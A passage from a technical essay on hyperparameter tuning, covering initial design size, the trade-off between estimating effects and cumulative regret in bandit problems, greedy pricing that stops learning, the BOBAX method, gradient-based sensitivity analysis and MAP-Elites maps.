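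It is also better to record the crashes as a separate yes-or-no outcome and analyse the loss only among the runs that finish. Ferreira and colleagues gave failed trials a score of 100, compared with about 1 for a successful run, to steer the optimizers away from them. This is sensible for a search, but in a sensitivity analysis nearly all the variance would come from running out of memory, which would hide the effects on the loss. The runs that finish are a selected group in which deep networks tend to have small batches, so the model of the loss has to include both depth and batch size.

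Narrowing a setting's range changes its measured importance as well as the computation required, as it did for $a$ in the earlier two-setting example. Ferreira and colleagues extracted their 14 settings automatically but set the ranges by hand, and any importance score for this space would depend on those ranges. Reports should give the ranges alongside the scores.

No design of practical size can fill a space with this many settings, as the cell counts in the autoresearch benchmark showed. If a fault occurs only when five settings are each in a particular quarter of their ranges, a design of 150 random trials has about a 14% chance of including even one configuration with the fault. The surrogate could pass its held-out test and still miss the fault.

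A team can run more trials with the same compute by using a smaller model, but some effects change with scale, so it would need to repeat a few of the trials on the full-sized model. Logging several outcomes, such as memory use, running time and scores on different tests, adds little work by comparison. If the trials are spread evenly over the possible settings, the team can analyze each outcome, as with level and cost in the flood example.

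### How much of the budget to set aside

The trials can also serve the search, because Bayesian optimization needs a starting set anyway. Common rules for its size give very different answers for $d$ settings:

| Rule | Trials for 14 settings | Share of one day's 288 trials |
|---|---|---|
| $d + 1$ | 15 | 5% |
| $2d + 1$ | 29 | 10% |
| $10d$ | 140 | 49% |

Bossek, Doerr and Kerschke (2020), in *Initial Design Strategies and their Effects on Sequential Model-Based Optimization*, made the broadest comparison. They tested starting sets that used from 10% to 100% of the budget on 720 problems, which combined 24 test functions, five numbers of settings and six budgets. Larger shares generally gave worse final results. A Halton sequence with 10% of the budget had the best median performance, but the type of design made little difference. Each of the 40 strategies was best on at least one problem,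 and the share hardly mattered on functions with many separate valleys. The test functions had no noise and at most ten settings.

Smaller studies also found no universal rule for the size of the starting set. *No-Regret Constrained Bayesian Optimization of Noisy and Expensive Hybrid Models* (2023) preferred $2d + 1$ points to the common $d + 1$. In *BOCoDe* (2026), doubling the starting set from $d$ to $2d$ gave equal or slightly better results on two of three problems. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization* (2020) varied the share given to the starting set from one-eighth to six-eighths and found little difference, though the largest share did slightly worse. A team may therefore be able to use a large starting set without losing much performance.

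These studies all scored the best configuration found. None measured how accurately the settings' effects could be estimated from the trials, so they don't show what share of trials is best to set aside for understanding those effects. Google recommends spending most of the time on exploration, but bases this advice on experience.

The number of effects to estimate is a better guide to how many trials to set aside than a fixed percentage of the budget. Fitting a separate quadratic curve for each of the benchmark's 13 numerical settings takes 27 coefficients, and adding every pairwise interaction brings the total to 105. Setting aside 10% of one day's trials gives 29, which is barely enough for the curves and far too few for the interactions. Half a day's trials could be enough to estimate both if the quadratic form is roughly right. Methods that choose each trial both to learn about the effects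 and to optimize may need fewer.

Running the space-filling trials at the start helps the optimizer most, but they can't detect anything that changes later. Drawing a fixed share of trials from the same space-filling sequence throughout the search solves this, because a bug fix or slow drift will show up as a shift in results between the early and late ones. Neither approach puts many trials near the best configuration, because nobody knows in advance where it is. Checking how far each setting can move from its best value without hurting the result therefore takes a final set of trials around that configuration, with wide enough steps and several seeds.

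A team could combine all three over two days. Of 576 trials, it might use 150 for the initial design, keep 60 for the final check, and take every tenth trial in between from the spread-out sequence. That would leave the optimizer about 330 trials, slightly more than TPE ran in its one-day search. No study supports these exact numbers, but they give a fair idea of the extra computing time, about one day for a search that would otherwise take one.

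## What it costs to learn effects while optimizing

The search's own trials can measure the effects to some extent, which reduces the need for spread-out trials. But measuring precisely how much worse an option is takes repeated trials of that option, and a search for the best result runs few trials of the worse options.

### The price of one comparison

Take a program that repeatedly chooses between two configurations. Their average losses differ by $D$, and single trials have a standard deviation of $s$. If the program runs the worse configuration $n$ times, the estimated difference has a variance of at least $s^2/n$, however often it runs the better one. Each trial of the worse configuration also adds $D$ to the cumulative regret, which comes to $nD$. Multiplying the two gives

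$$\text{variance} \times \text{regret} \;\ge\; \frac{s^2}{n} \times nD = s^2 D$$

The number of trials cancels out, so no choice of $n$ makes both quantities small. Halving the standard error quadruples the regret.

Suppose two configurations differ by 0.01 and the noise in each trial has a standard deviation of 0.02. To estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.005, half its size, the program must run the worse configuration at least 16 times, for a regret of at least 0.16. If it splits its trials evenly, it needs 32 of each. If it stops testing the worse configuration after four trials, the standard error is at least 0.01, as large as the difference. The program may well have picked the right configuration, but its results are too noisy to show how much the choice mattered.

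When earlier results determine how many trials each option gets, sample averages are biased, so the formula $s^2/n$ is only approximate. Zhao, Wang and Ji also note this bias in *Randomized Multiarm Bandits*.

A cleverer rule for choosing trials can't escape the trade-off in general. Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, studied it as a multi-armed bandit problem, the standard name for repeated choices among options with unknown average payoffs. Let $e$ be the expected error of the estimated difference and $R$ the cumulative regret. They proved that for any rule and any method of estimation, there is some problem in which

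$$e\sqrt{R} \;\ge\; \text{a positive constant}$$

and the constant doesn't shrink as trials accumulate. Squaring both sides gives the same relation as in the simple calculation.

The proof compares two problems that are identical except for how bad the worse option is. Only trials of that option can distinguish them, and each one adds to the regret. If the regret is low, the two problems produce nearly the same records, so any estimate must often be wrong in at least one of them.

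People can still choose how to balance this trade-off. In Simchi-Levi and Wang's method, the program tries both options until one is clearly worse, then keeps trying the worse one with probability $1/(2t^{\alpha})$ at trial $t$, where the user sets $\alpha$. If the program could identify the worse option immediately, that option would get about 500 of 1,000 trials with $\alpha = 0$, 31 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and four with $\alpha = 1$.

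The simulations used two options with average rewards of 0.8 and −0.8 and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. A standard bandit method called UCB, which picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate, had the lowest regret. An even random split gave the most precise estimates and the highest regret. With larger values of $\alpha$, the estimates were still close to the truth on average but varied more between experiments. With three options, the estimated difference between the best two was more precise than the one between the second and third, because the program always dropped the third option first.

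Later papers extended the trade-off to other settings. *Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference* (2024) proves a similar limit for experiments in which one participant's treatment affects others. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (2026) covers choices among combinations of options, including the case most like tuning, where the program receives only one result for the whole combination.

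Minimizing regret as far as possible can also be wasteful. *Beyond ATE* (2025) considers experiments in which the better option depends on a participant's characteristics. In one part of the population the options are hard to tell apart, so any method accumulates a lot of regret there. In another part the better option is obvious, and a method that minimizes regret almost never tries the other one, so its estimate of the difference there stays poor. The program could spend as much regret on the easy part as it already spends on the hard part. Total regret would roughly double but grow at the same rate as before, and the error in the easy part would shrink steadily with more participants. (This is a result about growth rates, and a hospital might care a great deal about a doubling.)

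### Greedy choices that stop learning

A program that always takes the best-looking option can end up with a permanently wrong estimate of an effect. The classic example is a shop that sets its price from a fitted demand line. Suppose average sales at price $p$ are really $10 - p$. Revenue is $p(10 - p)$, so the best price is 5, which brings in 25. After a few noisy early sales, the shop believes that sales are $12 - 1.5p$. Its best price under that belief is 4, where it expects to sell 6, which is also the true average at that price.

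Every later sale therefore seems to confirm the shop's belief. The shop overestimates the effect of price by half, and more sales at the same price will never correct the error. It also has little reason to suspect a problem, because its revenue of 24 is only 4% below the best possible.

*Risk-Sensitive Learning and Pricing for Demand Response* (2016) studies how an electricity company should set prices. It describes how a policy that sets each price as if its current model were correct, without accounting for how that price affects later estimates, may vary prices too little to reveal how strongly customers respond to them. Economists call this incomplete learning.

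Taylor and Anderson (1976), in *Some Experimental Results on the Statistical Properties of Least Squares Estimates*, simulated a greedy rule that refits a line after each result and then acts as if the fit were exact. Their simulations suggested that the rule would always converge to the right answer, but Lai and Robbins (1982), in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control*, showed that it can get stuck at the edge of the permitted range.

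Greedy rules can learn very slowly even when they don't get stuck. Taylor (1976), in *Methods of Efficient Parameter Estimation in Control Problems*, found that under several well-known rules the variance of the estimates falls extremely slowly as data accumulate. Taylor proposed alternatives that learn faster and perform only slightly worse, but their performance declined as the number of effects to estimate grew, which is discouraging for anyone with 14 settings.

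Planning ahead doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) recounts a result by the economist Andrew McLennan about a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is correct. A seller following the policy with the best average revenue sometimes stops experimenting before learning which curve it is, because further experiments would cost more than the seller expects to gain from them. The paper calls this unsettling, since a real seller faces only one market and gets no comfort from good results averaged over hypothetical ones. It describes a modified policy that always identifies the right curve, though perhaps with lower average revenue.

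Whether a seller can learn from greedy choices depends on what is unknown. If the shop already knew that each extra unit of price reduces sales by one, selling 6 at a price of 4 would be enough to work out the whole line relating sales to price. *On Dynamic Pricing with Covariates* (2021) shows more generally that a seller who knows the effect of price doesn't need to experiment with it. Outside changes can also help. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) cites work on shops with limited stock, whose best price shifts as the stock runs down, so a nearly greedy policy varies prices enough to learn their effect. The same paper describes a worse case, in which an advertising program bids nothing and so gets no clicks, which leaves it without data that could change its bid.

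An optimizer can have the same problem. If its surrogate wrongly predicts that high weight decay is harmful, it may run every trial at low weight decay, where the predictions are accurate, and never correct the error. The uncertainty terms in Bayesian optimization make this less likely, but only while the untested region might still contain the best configuration.

### Why bad trials are cheaper in a design search

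In pricing, regret is lost revenue, and in a medical trial it is harm to patients. During most design searches, nobody uses the configurations being tested. In *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) illustrate this contrast with a trial of treatments for a severe disease and a test of several formulas for a skin cream. Testing a poor cream does little harm, and only the formula that is sold matters. Their work began with a program for the board game Go that simulated possible moves before choosing one. Simulating a bad move took no more computing time than simulating a good one.

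The same is often true in tuning. In the autoresearch benchmark, a successful trial takes about five minutes whether its score is good or bad. The 16 trials of the worse configuration in the earlier example would take 80 minutes on one GPU, and the regret of 0.16 would affect no one.

What counts for the final user is the simple regret, the shortfall of the configuration that the search recommends. Bubeck and colleagues proved that low cumulative regret puts a floor under it. Suppose that a method's cumulative regret after $n$ trials is guaranteed to be at most a constant times $\varepsilon(n)$. With at least three options, each of which either succeeds or fails, there is always some ordering of the options for which

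$$\text{expected simple regret} \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-C\,\varepsilon(n)}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best two options and $C$ is a constant that depends on the problem. The best methods keep cumulative regret to the order of $\ln n$, so their simple regret can fall no faster than a power of $n$. An even split among the options makes it fall exponentially, which is eventually much faster.

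A program that minimizes regret can fail to correct for early bad luck. If the best option succeeds 60% of the time, it has a 1% chance of failing in all of its first five trials, and the program may then not try it again for a long time. Splitting trials evenly keeps testing that option, and the chance that it fails 50 times in a row is about $10^{-20}$.

The theorem is about very long searches, so it does not show that spreading trials evenly would produce better winners in shorter ones. Bubeck and colleagues found that with many options and a moderate number of trials, UCB makes better recommendations than an even split because it quickly concentrates on the promising options. By the time the even split overtakes it, the simple regret is often too small for a computer to represent accurately. A search of a few hundred trials is unlikely to reach that stage, and in the autoresearch benchmark,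 random search did clearly worse than the optimizers.

Nor do methods designed for a good final choice necessarily measure effects well. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes one called Successive Rejects, which discards the worst remaining option after each phase. The difficulty of its task depends on

$$H = \sum_{i \ne i^*} \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}$$

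where $\Delta_i$ is how far option $i$ falls short of the best option, $i^*$. An option that is 0.01 worse contributes 10,000 to this sum, and one that is 0.1 worse contributes only 100. The method therefore saves most of its trials for near ties and learns least about the options with the largest effects.

The main drawback of learning effects during a design search is losing the improvement that the same trials could have brought. Near the end of a search, this loss is usually small. Lourie and colleagues derived a formula for random search in which the expected gap between the best result and the optimum shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/\gamma}$, where $n$ is the number of trials and $\gamma$ is the effective number of settings. With $\gamma = 2$, removing 60 of 300 trials from the search makes the gap 25% larger. A gap of 0.004 would grow to 0.005, a change far below the noise of 0.02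 in the earlier examples. The loss could be larger if an optimizer would have used those 60 trials better than random search, as it might.

In some searches, as in a medical trial, testing a bad option can do harm. A company that tunes a recommendation system on live traffic tests every bad configuration on real users, and a robot with bad settings can damage itself. In those cases, the theorems about cumulative regret apply directly.

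### Alternating between searching and learning

In a 2022 paper that followed their study of misleading effect curves, Moosbauer and colleagues designed BOBAX, a search method that both optimizes and estimates effects. It alternates between trials that maximize expected improvement, as in ordinary Bayesian optimization, and trials expected to reveal the most about a partial dependence curve.

To choose the second kind, the program has to calculate how informative each candidate would be:

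1. It draws 20 possible loss surfaces that are consistent with the record so far.
2. On each surface, it works out all the values that the curve would average.
3. It adds those values to the surrogate as if they were real results.
4. It checks how much less uncertain the surrogate then is about each candidate.

For a Gaussian process, the score of a candidate $x$ is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = \ln \sigma(x) - \overline{\ln \sigma_{\text{curve}}(x)}$$

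where $\sigma_{\text{curve}}(x)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the curve's values are known, and the bar is an average over the 20 surfaces. Suppose that two candidates both have an uncertainty of 0.10. If knowing the curve's values would reduce it to 0.02 for the first and 0.08 for the second, their scores are 1.61 and 0.22. The calculation seems backwards, since the program wants to learn about the curve from the trial. But information is symmetric. If the curve's values say a lot about the result at $x$, the result at $x$ says equally much about them.

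Moosbauer and colleagues tested the method on five mathematical functions with two to six settings. They gave each search 30 trials per setting and repeated it 20 times. The table compares each method's curve error with that of random search, and its regret with that of ordinary Bayesian optimization.

| Method | Curve error, halfway | Curve error, end | Relative regret, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0 | 0 | 951 |
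| Ordinary Bayesian optimization | 39% higher | 67% higher | 0 |
| Always try the most uncertain configuration | 8% lower | 14% higher | 1,887 |
| Only trials chosen for the curve | 20% lower | about equal | 1,409 |
| BOBAX | 16% lower | 3% higher | 3.26 |

BOBAX produced much better curves than ordinary Bayesian optimization at every stage of the search. It beat random search only in the earlier part. By the end, random search had run enough trials to produce equally good curves, though it was very poor at finding the optimum.

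The paper describes BOBAX as on par with ordinary Bayesian optimization, although BOBAX's relative regret of 3.26 means it missed the optimum by about 4.3 times as much. The absolute gap is small because ordinary Bayesian optimization gets extremely close to the optimum on these smooth functions. If it missed by 0.0001, BOBAX would miss by about 0.0004 and random search by about 0.1. Few people would notice the difference between 0.0001 and 0.0004 in a trained model.

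Much simpler schemes also helped. In an appendix, Moosbauer and colleagues ranked 17 methods by curve error and by regret, then averaged the two ranks, so a lower average is better.

| Method | Average rank at the end |
|---|---|
| BOBAX, every second trial for the curve | 4.88 |
| BOBAX, every tenth trial for the curve | 5.14 |
| Bayesian optimization, every second trial random | 5.49 |
| Bayesian optimization, every tenth trial random | 5.78 |
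| Lower confidence bound, largest exploration weight | 6.22 |
| Ordinary Bayesian optimization | 6.28 |
| Random search | 6.92 |

Making every second trial random achieved more than half of BOBAX's improvement in rank over ordinary Bayesian optimization, and it takes one line of code. Raising the exploration weight barely improved the rank. Ranks don't show how large the differences were, and they give equal weight to two goals that a team may value differently. Still, these results lend some support to mixing a steady share of spread-out trials into a search.

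The surrogate also had a considerable advantage in the tests. Before each search, which had only 60 to 180 trials, the researchers used 200 random trials of the function to set the Gaussian process's parameters, such as how quickly the loss varies along each setting. All the methods shared this advantage, so the comparison between them is fair, but a real search would have to learn these parameters as it went. Moosbauer and colleagues warn that choosing them well is crucial to the method's performance.

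### BOBAX on neural networks

Their second test tuned five settings of a neural network on 15 datasets. As in the 2021 study, they used models fitted to earlier training runs instead of real training. They used an adaptive version of BOBAX, which runs the curve trials until the average confidence band is within 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on either side of the curve, then only optimizes.

| Method | Trials to reach that precision | Final curve error | Final classification error |
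|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 14.9 | 0.49 | 22.6% |
| Ordinary Bayesian optimization | 22.6 | 0.57 | 19.4% |
| Only trials chosen for the curves | 9.9 | 0.51 | 24.0% |
| Adaptive BOBAX | 11.6 | 0.52 | 19.9% |

(Captions in the appendix describe the first column's measure as a percentage of the trials, so the figures may not be counts.)

Adaptive BOBAX reached the target in about half as many trials as ordinary Bayesian optimization. Its final network was half a percentage point worse, but it kept about 80% of the gain over random search. This is a good trade-off for a team that wants to look at the curves early and perhaps adjust the search space.

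Adaptive BOBAX improved the final curves only modestly. Ordinary Bayesian optimization's curve error was only 16% above random search's, compared with 67% on the mathematical functions, and adaptive BOBAX removed slightly more than half of the 16% gap. One reason may be that it probably ran fewer than ten curve trials before switching to optimizing. Another may be that some settings have simple effects, which any method learns quickly. Moosbauer and colleagues recommend leaving such settings out of the calculation once their curves are precise enough.

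As with the regional curves, a narrow band doesn't guarantee an accurate curve. When a Gaussian process's parameters are fixed in advance, as they were here, its stated uncertainty depends only on where the trials are, not on their results. The first column of the table therefore measures how quickly each method covered the space. A team should still check the surrogate on held-out trials before switching to pure optimization.

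Choosing each trial used to learn the curves took between a few seconds and a few minutes. That hardly matters when training takes hours, but it could use a noticeable part of the budget in a benchmark with five-minute runs. Choosing trials for their information about all the curves together worked nearly as well for a single setting as targeting that setting alone, so a team doesn't need to decide in advance which effects to learn.

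### Trials chosen to measure sensitivity

Besides estimating effect curves, a program can choose trials to learn which settings matter most, an approach called *active learning*. *On Active Learning for Gaussian Process-based Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2023) notes that finding the unimportant settings early lets a program drop them and speed up the rest of the work.

Belakaria, Letham and colleagues (2024), in *Active Learning for Derivative-Based Global Sensitivity Analysis with Gaussian Processes*, target the average squared slope of the outcome along each setting:

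$$\nu_i = \int \left(\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 dx$$

This measure is closely related to Morris screening, but it uses squared slopes instead of the absolute effects of fixed steps. For the earlier loss, $4(a - 0.5)^2 + (b - 0.5)^2$, it is 5.33 for $a$ and 0.33 for $b$.

A small $\nu_i$ guarantees that a setting matters little. If every setting is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a setting's total Sobol index can't exceed $\nu_i / (\pi^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y))$. For $b$, this limit is 36% and the true index is 6%. For $a$, the limit is well above 100%, so it doesn't constrain the index. The measure is therefore better for ruling out unimportant settings than for ranking the rest.

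A Gaussian process predicts slopes as well as values, so the program can pick the trial that should be most informative about the slopes. This is often a point next to an earlier trial, because two neighbouring results reveal the slope between them. Space-filling designs avoid such pairs, as do methods designed only to reduce uncertainty about the loss.

Belakaria and colleagues started each search with five random trials, then chose 30 more. Their problems had between two and 20 inputs and included simulations of how the thickness of a car's parts affects its weight and crash behaviour. Trials chosen to learn about the slopes consistently gave more accurate sensitivities than either quasi-random sequences or trials chosen to reduce uncertainty about the outcome. The advantage was largest with 15 or 20 inputs, where the other methods hardly improved as trials accumulated. Adding a close neighbour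 to each point of a space-filling design didn't help much, so it evidently matters where the pairs are placed.

These experiments had no noise, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to tune a neural network. If the noise has standard deviation $s$, the slope between two trials a distance $h$ apart has a standard error of $\sqrt{2}\,s/h$. With $s = 0.02$, that is 0.57 for trials 0.05 apart and 0.06 for trials 0.5 apart. The slope of the earlier loss along $b$ never exceeds 1, so a close pair would give a very poor estimate of it. The method's formulas can allow for noise, which would presumably lead to pairs that are further apart, but the tests don't show how much of the method's advantage would remain.

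Lambert, Helbert and Lauvernet (2026), in *Gradient-based Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, object that the earlier method scores a trial only by the information it provides at its own location. Their preferred rule estimates how much the trial would reduce uncertainty about slopes across the whole space, and accounts for correlations between the slopes along different settings. They started with five trials per input and added ten more for each.

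Their rule gave the most accurate slope measures throughout. Belakaria and colleagues had also tried rules that look at the whole space and found little benefit, but they used far fewer trials per input in most cases and did not include the correlations. The results for total Sobol indices were much less clear. The new rules were about as good as the alternatives and sometimes better, but randomized additions occasionally did best. Lambert and colleagues suggest that 15 well-spread trials per input were enough to approximate most of the test functions. For the benchmark's 14 settings, that would be 210 trials, compared with 150 in the earlier plan.

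One of the rules they tested shows that a rule designed for learning can still waste trials. It always picks the configuration where the slopes are most uncertain. In a two-dimensional example, it kept returning to the same points on the boundary because a single noise-free result there did nothing to reduce that uncertainty.

None of these sensitivity methods searches for a good configuration. A team could alternate them with an ordinary optimizer, as BOBAX alternates its two kinds of trial, but these papers didn't test that combination.

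### Maps of the best result in each niche

Quality-diversity search also collects trials far from the overall winner, for a different reason. It looks for a varied set of good solutions. The best-known version is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. Somebody first chooses a few features to vary, such as a network's depth and memory use, and divides their ranges into cells. The program then works as follows:

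1. It tests some random configurations and puts each in the cell that matches its features.
2. It picks a configuration from one of the cells and alters it at random.
3. It tests the new configuration and finds its cell.
4. If the cell is empty or the new configuration beats the one there, the new configuration takes the place.

The program compares each configuration only with others in its cell, so it keeps working on shallow networks even when deep ones are better. The result is a map of the best performance found in each cell. An engineer whose memory limit shrinks can look up a good configuration that fits.

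It is tempting to read such a map as showing the effect of each feature. Take four made-up losses for two depths and two learning rates:

| | Low learning rate | High learning rate | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.15 |
| 12 layers | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The map contains only the "Best" column, in which the loss is 0.1 lower with 12 layers than with six. That is the right comparison for someone who will retune the learning rate after changing the depth. Two other figures are also correct. Doubling the depth raises the loss by 0.9 if a high learning rate is left unchanged, and a partial dependence curve would show an increase of 0.35.

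The map can mislead in other ways. As with the slices in Google's plots, the best score in a cell tends to be better when the cell has more trials. Also, some features, such as memory use, are outcomes that nobody can set directly. Reducing memory use through a smaller batch may affect the loss quite differently from reducing it through a narrower network.

The full log is more useful than the map for learning about effects because it includes all the configurations that lost their places in the map and many trials in regions an ordinary optimizer would have abandoned. But coverage is even only across the chosen features. Two features with ten intervals each make 100 cells, which a few hundred trials can begin to fill, but no search could cover all 14 settings this way. Within each cell, the program still concentrates on whatever has worked, so the log remains biased evidence about the effects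 of the other 12 settings.
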